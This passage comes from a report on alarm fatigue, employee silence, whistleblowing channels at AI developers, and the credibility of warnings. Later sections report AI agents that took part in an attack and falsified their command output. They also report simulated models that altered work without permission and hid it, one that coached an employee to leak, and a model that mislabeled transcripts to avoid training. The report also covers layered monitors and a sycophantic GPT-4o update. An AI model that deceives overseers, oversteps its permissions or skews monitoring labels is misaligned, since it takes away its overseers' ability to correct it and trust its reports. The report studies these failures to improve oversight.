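Newer evidence suggests that nurses and doctors still respond quickly to the most serious alarms when alarms are frequent. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 396,011 alarms recorded at three Swedish emergency departments. The two busier ones averaged an alarm every 30 seconds. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. It took 128 extra alarms an hour to lengthen the high-severity response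 time by one second, but only about five to lengthen the low-severity response time by the same amount.

An alarm every 30 seconds is 120 an hour. If the relationship held, doubling that rate would add about one second to the response time for a serious alarm and 25 seconds for a minor one. Severity grades therefore seem to protect attention to the most serious alarms, provided the grades are right. A real danger mislabeled as minor would wait behind many other alarms. The study also measured only how quickly staff confirmed an alarm, which they can do without dealing with its cause.

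Many responses to alarms are poor even when prompt. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* counted a response in intensive care as effective if a nurse checked the type of alarm, interpreted the signs, and dealt with the cause or told a doctor. Silencing an alarm without investigating it counted as ineffective, as did ignoring it. Nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual on handling them and to 46.9% afterwards. Written guidance seems to help somewhat, but more than half of alarms still got an ineffective response.

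### Evidence that people keep responding

Air traffic controllers seem to cope much better with false alarms. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 automated alerts that two aircraft might come too close. About 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across control centers. Controllers at the centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

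This is good evidence that skilled people can work with an unreliable alarm, but it may not apply to AI developers. Controllers were already watching the aircraft, so the alarm was a backup and they could see whether it was right. Hardly anyone watches an AI agent's run as it happens. People also have much more reason to keep opening alerts when they find that nearly half are false than when they find that 99% are.

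*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) casts doubt on the tornado result. In four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, residents thought tornado warnings were more accurate than they were. About three-quarters of these warnings are false alarms. The actual share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether that person took protective action, and people who believed there were more false alarms were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

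These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Simmons and Sutter. Deaths are a firmer measure than survey answers, which depend on what people remember or are willing to admit about their behavior. But people in the survey reported directly on the step that the casualty study had to infer. The survey also suggests why the public may be more forgiving of false alarms than a professional reviewer. A household gets few warnings and often never learns how many were false, while someone who closes a hundred alerts a week knows exactly how many were.

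*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) falls between the two sides. In its experiment, participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer that was sometimes wrong. Salting cost money, and failing to salt before a freeze brought a large penalty. Participants made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was very high or very low. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference. Telling participants how likely a freeze was improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

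This suggests that developers should give each alert an estimated probability of being real. The break-even rule requires that estimate, and "1% likely, but above our line for stopping" is easier to act on than a warning that has been wrong ninety-nine times. Developers would have to base the estimate on records of how earlier alerts turned out, and for the rarest dangers there may be hardly any real cases to count.

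The evidence that many alarms slow people's responses is fairly strong, at least for alarms they consider minor. The evidence that false alarms make people disregard a serious warning is weaker and depends on the setting. None of these studies covers people who review alerts about AI agents. Their work probably resembles the nurses' more than the controllers', because the alerts are frequent and most reveal no real problem.

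### Alerts that are accurate but apparently harmless

Security analysts are an even closer comparison, since some of them work at AI companies. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's networks, and interviewed 21. The title suggests how bad the problem can be. A small study of opinions can't establish how common false alarms are across the industry, but this one does explain what analysts mean by the term.

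Many of the alerts that analysts called false were correct detections of real activity that had a legitimate explanation, such as an administrator running an unusual script. The study calls these "benign triggers". A more accurate detector would still raise them, because the activity matches what it was designed to detect. To recognize them, the analyst needs to know what the organization is doing that day.

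AI developers cause many false alarms themselves, because they deliberately ask models to hack and misbehave in tests. This makes it risky to close an alert as soon as someone traces it to a legitimate activity, as may have happened on June 27. A careful reviewer also has to check whether the test permitted the specific action, which can take much longer than identifying the test.

The wording of a pause rule can therefore determine whether a team has to pause. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, a team does not have to pause if it can show conclusively that the flag is a "false positive". If that term covers only cases where the monitor was wrong about what the agent did, the June port sweep would have required a pause. Security analysts often also use the term for alerts that have an innocent explanation, and under that definition the responders could have let the test run, as they did.

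If staff record correct alerts about authorized behavior as false alarms, the monitor will look less accurate than it is, and someone may adjust it to ignore behavior it should keep flagging. A separate category for "real, but authorized" alerts would prevent this with little extra work.

### How OpenAI filters and grades its alerts

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a monitoring system with more layers than the invented example. The first layer is a set of activation probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity. Above them are a reviewer model, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation, followed by the human response. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, but filtering cannot produce an alert about work that a monitor does not cover.

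A first layer that is cheap to run can check everything, and the later layers filter out most of the false alarms before they reach people. But real cases can get lost at every layer, just as warnings can at every handover. If four layers in a row each kept 90% of the real cases, about 66% would remain. OpenAI could avoid some of this loss by sending certain alerts straight to a person, regardless of the later layers' results.

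Security alerts at the company go through a similar filter. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that AI systems triage almost all initial alerts before human analysts get them. This should reduce alarm fatigue, since software does not get tired. But analysts who see only the selected alerts can't easily tell what the software has wrongly discarded, and software that makes a mistake on one alert is likely to repeat it on every similar alert.

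To find such errors, reviewers have to examine what the system did not flag. OpenAI audits its current internal traffic and tests the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. It needs both because audits are poor at finding rare dangers. In the invented example, the monitor misses one dangerous run among about 999,000 that it does not flag, so a random audit of 10,000 of those runs would have only a 1% chance of finding it. Recorded and simulated cases solve that problem, but only for behavior that somebody has already seen or imagined.

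OpenAI also grades alerts by severity. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity being detected. For the most severe alerts, such as a violation of a critical security boundary, it pages people at any hour, and they may end the experiment. This fits the Swedish hospital findings, because staff can respond quickly to severe alarms as long as there aren't too many of them. The published procedure doesn't include the number of pages OpenAI expects, and that number will largely determine whether the procedure works. In the invented example, pausing whenever there was doubt would mean at most 18 pauses after the second check, but up to 1,009 without it.

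To calculate the positive predictive value of a company's alerts, an outsider would need to know how many alerts there were at each grade, how many received human review, and how many turned out to be real. Even then, a small number of confirmed cases might mean either that the models behaved well or that reviewers dismissed too many alerts.

OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model can pause a single session and alert the user, who can look at what happened and let the model continue if the alarm was false. This takes a few minutes of one person's time, so by the break-even rule a pause can be worthwhile even when the chance of real danger is very small. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. They caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But replaying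 known misbehavior can't measure how often the monitor would interrupt harmless work. The user is also waiting for the model to finish, and after enough false alarms may resume the session without reading why it stopped.

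## Whether the person who sees a problem reports it

Filters and severity grades only help with alerts that software raises. A person who notices a model doing something odd, as a team at OpenAI did in late May, has to decide whether to tell anyone. Studies of other workplaces suggest that people often keep what they notice to themselves, even when they think it matters.

### Why employees keep quiet

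Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in fields such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. Of these, 34 (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise something important with their bosses. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up where they worked, 23% said they were not, and the rest said they could talk only to certain people or about certain subjects.

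The people who kept quiet most often feared that others would think badly of them and that this would damage relationships they valued. One man who raised a concern about company policies was told that he should shut up and that he was becoming a troublemaker. He dropped the matter because he couldn't risk losing his job.

They most often avoided discussing the performance of a colleague or boss (37.5%), and 35% avoided problems with how the organization worked. People who could discuss only some subjects were mostly comfortable talking about specific tasks and projects. An engineer at an AI developer might therefore readily mention an odd login but hesitate to say that a colleague's test has poor containment, though both could concern the same event.

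The 85% is not a reliable estimate for workers in general, because the interviewees were part-time business students who had volunteered for a study about speaking up. It also includes anyone who had stayed silent even once in their job.

*Silence That May Kill* (Bienefeld and Grote, 2012), a much larger study, found a similar reluctance among aircrew, even with lives at stake. The 1,751 cockpit and cabin crew surveyed recalled staying silent in half of the episodes in which they could have spoken up. Their main reasons were fear of damaging relationships, fear of punishment, and operational pressure. Bienefeld and Grote point out that decades of training in crew communication had not solved the problem.

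First officers and pursers (the heads of cabin crew) stayed silent most often. Both work directly under the captain, and a purser also passes on what other cabin crew have noticed. If team leads at an AI company behave the same way, they could fail to pass on a warning from the person who saw the problem.

Besides fear, employees stay silent because they believe speaking up would make no difference. This was the third most common reason among the 40 employees, according to NYU Stern's *Professor Frances Milliken and Professor Elizabeth Morrison's joint research on employee silence*. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* summarizes later research by Morrison and two colleagues, who found in a laboratory experiment and two surveys that feeling powerless plays a key role in silence.

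An employee's choice is similar to the company's choice about whether to pause, with one more thing to guess. As before, *p* is the chance that the danger is real. Let *q* be the chance that a report would change anything, *B* the value the employee places on preventing the harm, and *c* the personal cost of speaking up. Reporting is then worthwhile to the employee when:

p × q × B > c

Hardly anyone calculates like this, and some people will speak up whatever the consequences. But the formula shows what a company can change. Anonymity and protection against retaliation lower *c*, but they won't persuade an employee who thinks *q* is close to zero, because then even a small *c* is enough to deter them. When OpenAI's executives told two employees that testing had to keep to the schedule, they may also have lowered *q* for any colleague who heard about it.

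Employees who are neither afraid nor resigned may still assume that somebody else is dealing with the problem. Suppose, as an invented example, that a lone witness reports a problem 60% of the time, but each of five witnesses reports it only 15% of the time because each expects the others to. The chance that anyone reports it is then 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%, slightly lower than with one witness. It can therefore be risky to assume that a problem will be reported because a whole team saw it. Naming one person on each team to report odd model behavior would make clear who is responsible, with little effort.

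### Whether formal reporting systems help

Since 2002, US law has required public companies to have a system for internal reports. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analyzed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 of these companies. Of those reports, 54.9% concerned personnel matters such as harassment, 8.1% concerned workplace safety, and only 0.7% concerned accounting, the subject the law was meant to address.

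Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives figures for lawsuits from an earlier version of the study, which covered just over 900 companies. Companies whose use of the internal reporting system was one standard deviation higher had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, they had 6.9% fewer lawsuits and paid 20.4% less. The researchers found no sign that heavier use of the system was associated with more reports to regulators.

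More reports don't necessarily mean more problems, because a company only receives reports about problems that employees are willing to mention. Imagine one company that has 100 problems and hears about 80 of them, and another that has 60 and hears about six. The first gets over 13 times as many reports, but its management is unaware of only 20 problems, compared with 54 at the second. A company can easily get zero reports by not telling employees that the reporting system exists. Yet many leadership teams aim for zero, Stubben and Welch wrote in a 2018 article for NAVEX Global, the company that supplied their data.

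The correlation doesn't prove that reports prevent lawsuits, because good management could produce both more reports and fewer lawsuits. The companies that used their systems most were older and more profitable, and those with weak corporate governance used them less. But serious problems at a company should bias the result the other way, by producing more reports and more lawsuits. Companies with more reports still had fewer lawsuits, which makes a real benefit somewhat more likely.

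Even if the benefit is real, it might not carry over to AI developers. All of these companies were required to have a reporting system, so the study compares heavy use with light use and doesn't show what happens when a company installs one. Most of the reports were about how people treated one another, which a personnel department can investigate over several weeks. The study doesn't show whether a technical warning would get a test stopped within hours.

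An internal whistleblowing system may do harm if misconduct is punished only mildly and hesitantly, as it usually is in practice. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) bases this conclusion on a laboratory experiment in which misconduct was punished this way. It also warns that a system can make a company look compliant when misconduct is widespread.

Employees seem willing to report problems internally first. Three-quarters of the people who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission for reporting misconduct had already raised it within their organizations, according to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*. But everyone in this group went on to tell a regulator, so the internal warnings counted here are ones that failed.

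### What AI developers' channels offer

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scores the reporting policies of eight AI companies, feature by feature. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. These are the scores out of ten for the five companies with the most developed policies, as of November 2025:

| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
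|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of people the policy protects | 10 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Broad but clear range of subjects | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Protection for reporting breaches of the safety framework | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Anonymous reporting with two-way contact | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Separate route for concerns about executives, such as to the board | 7 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Impartial person or department to receive reports | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
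| Independent investigators with technical expertise | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Acknowledgment within seven days | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feedback to the reporter within three months | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Right to appeal the outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero on all of these, and Alibaba scored well only on its range of subjects.

The best policies make it fairly safe to submit a report but promise very little about what happens next. In terms of the formula, they lower *c* but don't change *q*. Anthropic, for example, got full marks for anonymity and for the range of people it protects, but zero for its investigators. Such a policy might reassure an employee who stays silent for fear of losing a job, but it offers no reassurance to one who expects the report to be ignored.

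A low score for whistleblowing policy may only mean that a company has not made its practices public. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), although Google's code of conduct describes ways to raise concerns, and Google gave the institute more details privately. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that Anthropic planned to release its policy.

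Reporting channels can differ greatly between companies, as two companies' own answers to a July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute show. OpenAI said that its investigators could open a case on their own authority, even against senior management, hire outside experts without approval, and consult the company's own AI experts confidentially. At xAI, the personnel department was in charge and needed management's approval to investigate. It had no arrangement for getting technical expertise, and the policy did not provide for anonymous reports. xAI may have changed this by the time the institute gave it a score of 5 for anonymity four months later. Neither company had a deadline for acknowledging a report, updating the reporter or reaching a conclusion.

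OpenAI and xAI both accepted reports of credible safety concerns, including scenarios in which people lose control of a model, even if nobody had broken a specific rule. OpenAI also listed breaches of its public safety framework, while xAI instead listed misleading statements about AI capabilities.

OpenAI described an independent function in its answers, but Transformer pointed out that the reporting channels run through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. A lawyer who receives a report that a model is out of control has to think about what the company might later have to disclose in court. That could easily delay a report that an engineer needs to see within the hour.

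The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, also found large differences among seven developers in its review, *AI labs' internal channels*. They differed in scope, in protection against retaliation and in how independently reports are reviewed. AIWI separately rates companies only on how open they are about their policies because, it explains, outsiders cannot assess a system they cannot see.

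Even with better scores, these channels would be too slow for a misbehaving model. A company gets credit for acknowledging a report within seven days. If someone at OpenAI had used such a channel on July 5, the company could have met that standard by acknowledging the report on July 12, the day after the attack on Hugging Face began. Staff who notice odd behavior need an ordinary operational route, such as an on-call number that reaches someone who knows the test. The formal channel is more useful to someone who has already tried that route without success, or whose complaint is about the people who handle those reports.

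### The anonymous channel California requires

California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to give certain employees "a reasonable internal process" for reporting anonymously (quoted in Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). The process is for employees who believe in good faith that the company's activities present "a specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's rules for AI developers. A developer counts as large if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue of more than $500 million the previous year.

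The second ground also covers breaches of a developer's published safety framework, because the law makes that framework binding. An employee could therefore report that the company has skipped a step in its framework without having to argue that a catastrophe is likely.

The law also addresses the weakness in the companies' policies. The developer must send the reporter a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response. To update an anonymous reporter, it needs a two-way messaging system. It must also have a way for these reports to reach company leaders.

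But the channel has gaps that would have mattered at OpenAI. It covers employees based in California whose job is to assess or manage risk, which may exclude an infrastructure engineer who notices agents on a package server. A note from one agent asking others for a missing file would hardly have looked like a catastrophic risk. If someone had reported the message board on May 26, the first update would have been due around June 26, the day before the port sweep. The quoted provision sets no deadline for a decision.

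An employee may use the channel to report a good-faith belief, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause" for that belief. Someone with only a hunch might be able to report it without being protected.

The European Union's code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, is less specific. It asks companies to maintain channels for raising concerns and to let staff challenge decisions about risk. The code could help with the problem Milliken and colleagues found, because it covers open disagreement among staff as well as formal complaints.

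### AI agents that saw the problem and told no one

The agents themselves were the closest witnesses to the Hugging Face attack, and some questioned in their written reasoning whether it was ethical. METR and Redwood searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that alerted a human or considered doing so. They found none that alerted a human and only three to six, less than 0.5% of the total, that considered it.

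The agents' reasons for not reporting resemble some of the human ones. One agent considered reporting exposed credentials but concluded that this was not its task. Another recognized evidence of a serious breach at Hugging Face but had no user to notify. Agents that saw no way to reach a human did not try to find a way. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead. One of them found a private key in the logs and called for urgent containment, but its post alerted only other agents, many of which were taking part in the attack.

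The examples are too few to establish what usually stops an agent from reporting. METR also used agents to do the search and summarize the reasons, and these agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. METR could not rule out that they had made mistakes or given too charitable an account.

Still, two of the reasons suggest an easy remedy. A developer could tell every agent that reporting dangerous behavior is part of its task and give it a tool for messaging a person. Even rare reports could be useful. With an independent one-in-a-thousand chance that each of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board would use the tool, the chance of at least one report would have been about 70%. But the agents were not independent, because nearly all ran on the same model and read the same messages. Whatever kept one of them from reporting probably affected the rest.

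### A simulated agent that kept reporting

An agent with a different role and different instructions may be much more willing to speak up. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed Claude Opus 4.5 in a fictional Anthropic safety team as an assistant named Atlas. Its instructions were to "do the right thing, even when it's hard", and they included a history of leaders praising Atlas for helping staff to raise concerns.

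In the simulation, Anthropic was about to announce that a new model could resist a known attack, which fills a prompt with examples of a model giving forbidden answers. According to the announcement, the model withstood 150 examples, but Atlas found an older test in which the same model had failed at 15. Atlas told the head of evaluations, refused a request to move the old results out of sight, and then went to the team lead and the company's leadership. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) found in the transcripts that a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he had seen the files and was confident in the result.

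Up to this point, Atlas did what a good employee would do. It gave the evidence to people who could act on it, escalated when they deflected, and accepted the answer. It was also more persistent than many of the people in the silence studies, though an AI system doesn't depend on a salary.

Then the fictional company released the model, the head of evaluations resigned, and the folder with the old results disappeared. Atlas tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. Atlas then gave the evidence to Jenny, a hesitant junior employee, told her how she could still report the problem outside the company, and helped her write a post for researchers at other companies. It repeatedly told her she didn't have to act but kept sending her reasons to do so. Lynch and colleagues consider the internal escalation reasonable but object to what Atlas did afterward.

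This is a single transcript from a scenario that researchers built to find failures. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that such scenarios can be set up to produce a particular outcome. When the researchers ran a revised version 20 times on each of 13 models, leaks by the models themselves were rare. Claude Opus 4.7 sent or tried to send confidential information outside the company in three runs. Six models did so once each and the other six never did, for a total of nine cases in 260 runs. The researchers could not reliably count how often a model coached a person to leak.

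### How far to trust a warning from an AI system

An agent that can raise an alarm may also act without permission. In another of the simulations by Lynch and colleagues, models objected to an experiment they were supposed to help run. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs, though it told the team each time. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Intervening might prevent harm when the objection is sound, but if the model hides what it did, the people in charge can't consider its objection.

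AI systems may also distort what they report. The same researchers asked models to judge whether an AI agent had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript, the agent had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When told that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. The rate was 16.7% when it was told that the "compliant" label would be used that way, and 27.8% when no consequence was stated. Four models from other companies gave the wrong label between 1% and 14% of the time in the first condition, but the researchers had chosen cases that Claude models tend to care about, so the comparison between companies isn't fair.

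Any monitor built on a language model may fail to report an agent's action if it sympathizes with what the agent did, and a company would then see fewer alerts where its models agree with one another. A more precise definition of "non-compliant" reduced Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7%, although the model then often declined to give a label. A refusal is much less dangerous than a wrong label because the company can pass the case to a person. Developers should probably also avoid telling a monitor what will happen to the agent it is judging.

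On balance, agents' reports seem worth having, as long as a report can do no more than start an investigation. An agent working on a task may have information that a monitor reading its transcript would miss, and it can point to the file or login that prompted its report. A person can then check the claim against records that the agent cannot edit. The agent would have no authority to contact outsiders or stop other people's work. That limit won't always hold, since Atlas got around it by working through Jenny.

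Large numbers of agents could also overwhelm reviewers with false reports, as an oversensitive monitor can. Some of these reports might be deliberate. During the July incident, agents learned to falsify the recorded output of their own commands, and at least 96 of the transcripts METR examined contained such tests. One agent accidentally impersonated another, and agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. A developer's reporting tool would need at least as much protection, with the system itself recording which agent sent each report.

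## Which messengers and messages are believed

A company can establish exactly who sent a report and still not believe it. Belief is the third of the six stages, and the person deciding whether to believe a warning often can't inspect the danger directly. A director who gets a message about a training run usually hasn't read the transcripts and can only judge who sent the message, what is in it, and whether anyone else has independently noticed the same thing.

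### What makes a public warning believable

Lindell and Perry separate a messenger's expertise from their trustworthiness, and in a company one person may not have both. The researcher running a hacking test knows the most about what its agents are doing, but wants the test to finish. An auditor from another department loses nothing if the test stops, but may not know what a port sweep looks like. Mileti and Sorensen concluded that no single source is credible to everyone, so they favored warnings from a mix of sources, such as officials and scientists. An AI developer could similarly have a security engineer and a model researcher sign a warning together.

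Mileti and Sorensen also found that people respond better to warnings that are specific, consistent, clear and certain, and that include where the danger is, when it will arrive and what to do. Even when most alerts are false, a messenger can honestly provide certainty by being definite about the response while admitting doubt about the danger. For example, county officials can admit that they don't know whether a dam will hold and still tell everyone below it to leave by six o'clock.

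People may want a second source even when a warning is official, specific and certain. On January 13, 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency mistakenly warned the whole state of an incoming ballistic missile, and took 38 minutes to send a correction. The message told people to seek shelter immediately and ended with "This is not a drill." Many recipients rightly looked for sirens, news reports or another official statement to confirm it. But television and radio stations carried the same alert, so anyone who saw it on a phone and then on television still had only one source.

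How much a second source adds depends on whether it is independent. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% of model updates have a serious flaw. A careful tester complains about 60% of the flawed updates (*s*) and 10% of the sound ones (*f*). If *n* testers complain independently, then:

odds of a flaw after the complaints = odds before × (s / f)ⁿ

One complaint multiplies the odds of a flaw by six, which raises the chance from 1% to about 6%. Two independent complaints raise it to about 27%, and three to about 69%. But if the second and third testers complain only because they heard the first one complain, the chance stays at about 6%.

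The formula also shows when it is reasonable to disregard a messenger. A tester who complains about 60% of flawed updates and 60% of sound ones has a ratio of one, so that tester's complaints are no evidence that an update is flawed. But companies rarely record who raised concerns and whether those concerns proved correct, so a manager who thinks of someone as an alarmist may be relying on two or three memorable cases.

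### Managers who turn a deaf ear

Researchers who study failing software projects call managers' disregard of bad news the deaf effect. Keil and Robey coined the term after auditors told them they had reported troubled projects and been ignored or, in some cases, fired. *What happens when internal auditors experience that managers turn a deaf ear* (Sarens and Nuijten, 2016) examines 11 such cases and distinguishes managers who don't hear a warning from those who ignore it or overrule it. OpenAI's incident leaders, who did not know about the message board on July 6, appear not to have heard. The executives who answered two employees' emails by citing the schedule overruled them. A more credible messenger might have changed the executives' minds but could not have helped with the incident leaders, whom the message never reached.

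Cuellar, Keil and Johnson (2006), in *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects*, tested the effect of a messenger's credibility in a role-playing experiment where volunteers received bad news about a project from an internal auditor. The researchers varied the auditor's expertise and reliability, in part by describing an unreliable one as tending to "cry wolf". Volunteers considered the report more relevant when it came from a credible auditor, and those who found it relevant were more willing to change course. The auditor's gender also affected how relevant the report seemed, though it has no bearing on whether the auditor is right.

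In a follow-up, *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response*, Cuellar (2007) asked 105 undergraduates to play a project leader who had to launch a system or hold it for further testing, which is closer to the decision an AI developer faces before a release. The experiment also varied whether reporting problems was part of the messenger's job. Both the job and the messenger's credibility affected how relevant the warning seemed. Lee, Cuellar and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation*, also concluded that the messenger's role mattered. A manager may therefore take someone assigned to report odd model behavior more seriously than an infrastructure engineer who happened to notice it, which is another reason to name one such person on each team.

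The manager's relationship with the messenger matters too. *Collaborative Partner or Opponent* (Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur, 2016) reports two experiments in which people saw more risk, found the warning more relevant and were less willing to continue the project when the messenger was presented as a partner instead of an opponent. The difference was smaller when the researchers described the choice in terms of losses instead of gains, and larger when people felt they had a lot of control over the project.

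Verbraak-Kolevska repeated the comparison in two experiments with students in Belgium. Each student played a senior vice president at an insurance company whose new pension system would earn €60 million if it was first to market and reliable, and nothing if it was late or failed in its first month. An auditor had found serious weaknesses in the testing and advised a change of course. Some students read that the auditor had a long history of helping project teams, and others read that he had a long history of embarrassing them.

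| What differed between the groups | Students analyzed | Effect on wanting to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor was a partner, not an opponent (first experiment) | 78 | −0.41 |
| Auditor was a partner, not an opponent (second experiment) | 103 | −0.44 |
| Auditor had strong backing from the executive board | 78 | 0.00 |
| Auditor mentioned that most colleagues change course in this situation | 103 | −0.15 |

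These coefficients are standardized, and zero means no effect. In the first experiment, −0.41 means that students with a friendly auditor were about 0.8 standard deviations less inclined to continue than students with a hostile one. This difference is large, given that Mr. Johnson's findings were the same in both versions.

In *Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors* (Verbraak-Kolevska, 2018), the board's backing had no effect on average because it made students more willing to listen to an opponent and may have made them less willing to listen to a partner. Perhaps a helpful colleague with the board's authority starts to look like an enforcer. But only about 20 students read each version of the story, so this finding could easily be due to chance.

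The evidence for mentioning colleagues is also weak. In *Nudging with Descriptive Social Norms to Overcome the Deaf Effect*, Verbraak-Kolevska excluded 44 of the 147 students with usable answers because they could not correctly recall whether the auditor had mentioned colleagues. The effect among the rest was statistically significant only because the test looked for an effect in one direction. The more useful result may be that 30% of the students misremembered a sentence written partly in capital letters. Writers of warnings cannot assume that readers have taken in every line.

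All these experiments have the same weakness. The hostile version of the story described Mr. Johnson as "an opponent who is not to be trusted", so the students' lower trust in him is not surprising. The students in the first experiment had an average of three months' work experience, and the €60 million loss was fictional. Nuijten and colleagues got similar results from practitioners, but a small, overlapping group of researchers did most of this work and reused much the same scenario, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests.

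### Staff who challenge the plan

Outside project audits, managers also seem to prefer employees who agree with them. *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) used one field study and two experiments to compare employees who challenged the way things were done with employees who spoke up in support of it. Managers rated the challengers as worse performers and were less likely to endorse their ideas, partly because they saw the challengers as less loyal and more threatening.

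This is a problem for anyone who reports a dangerous model, since a request to stop work nearly always challenges somebody's plan. It also means that the fear Milliken and colleagues found among silent employees has some basis. An employee can reduce the problem by connecting the warning to something the manager already wants. "This will embarrass us a week after launch" is probably easier to accept than "we should not be launching this".

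But if an employee presents a warning as support and softens it until it no longer sounds like a challenge, the manager may not realize that the employee wants the work to stop. The advice also puts the whole burden on the person with less power. In *Whistleblowing Need not Occur if Internal Voices Are Heard*, a commentary on healthcare, Cleary and Doyle put more of the burden on the listener and call for "hearer courage". A company could encourage this by reviewing how managers responded to warnings, including those that turned out to be false.

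### GPT-4o and the testers who felt something was off

In April 2025, OpenAI had to choose between its testers' impressions and its measurements of an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. The update turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please the user. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release it.

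Before a release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behavior, followed by safety tests that could block a launch. The safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user could do with the model. Experienced staff also talked to each new model in what they called "vibe checks". Finally, the company ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one.

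Before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no test before release measured it. The company considered holding back the update on the testers' impressions alone, but launched it because users had responded well.

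OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later described the launch as "the wrong call".

The measurements agreed with one another, but they were far from independent. Among other changes, the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The A/B test also used those ratings, along with users' preferences between answers and their patterns of use. OpenAI had therefore trained the model partly to please users and then checked whether users were pleased. If people like a flattering model at least as much as a candid one, a sycophantic update is just as likely to do well in the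 A/B test as a sound one. The good result should not have reassured anyone about the testers' concern.

The testers' warning also lacked most of what makes a message persuasive. As OpenAI describes it, the warning was very vague and included neither a specific danger nor a recommended action. The testers did have expertise and an official role, and more than one of them had noticed something, although OpenAI does not say whether they did so independently.

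People can correctly warn that a model is misbehaving without knowing why. The testers would have found it hard to be much more precise about the cause, since OpenAI's staff gave different explanations even after the release. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, pointed to the effects of a system message, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. OpenAI later suggested that several training changes had each looked beneficial but had together weakened the main signal holding sycophancy in check.

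OpenAI promised to give qualitative evidence more weight, formally treating problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch on that evidence even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release.

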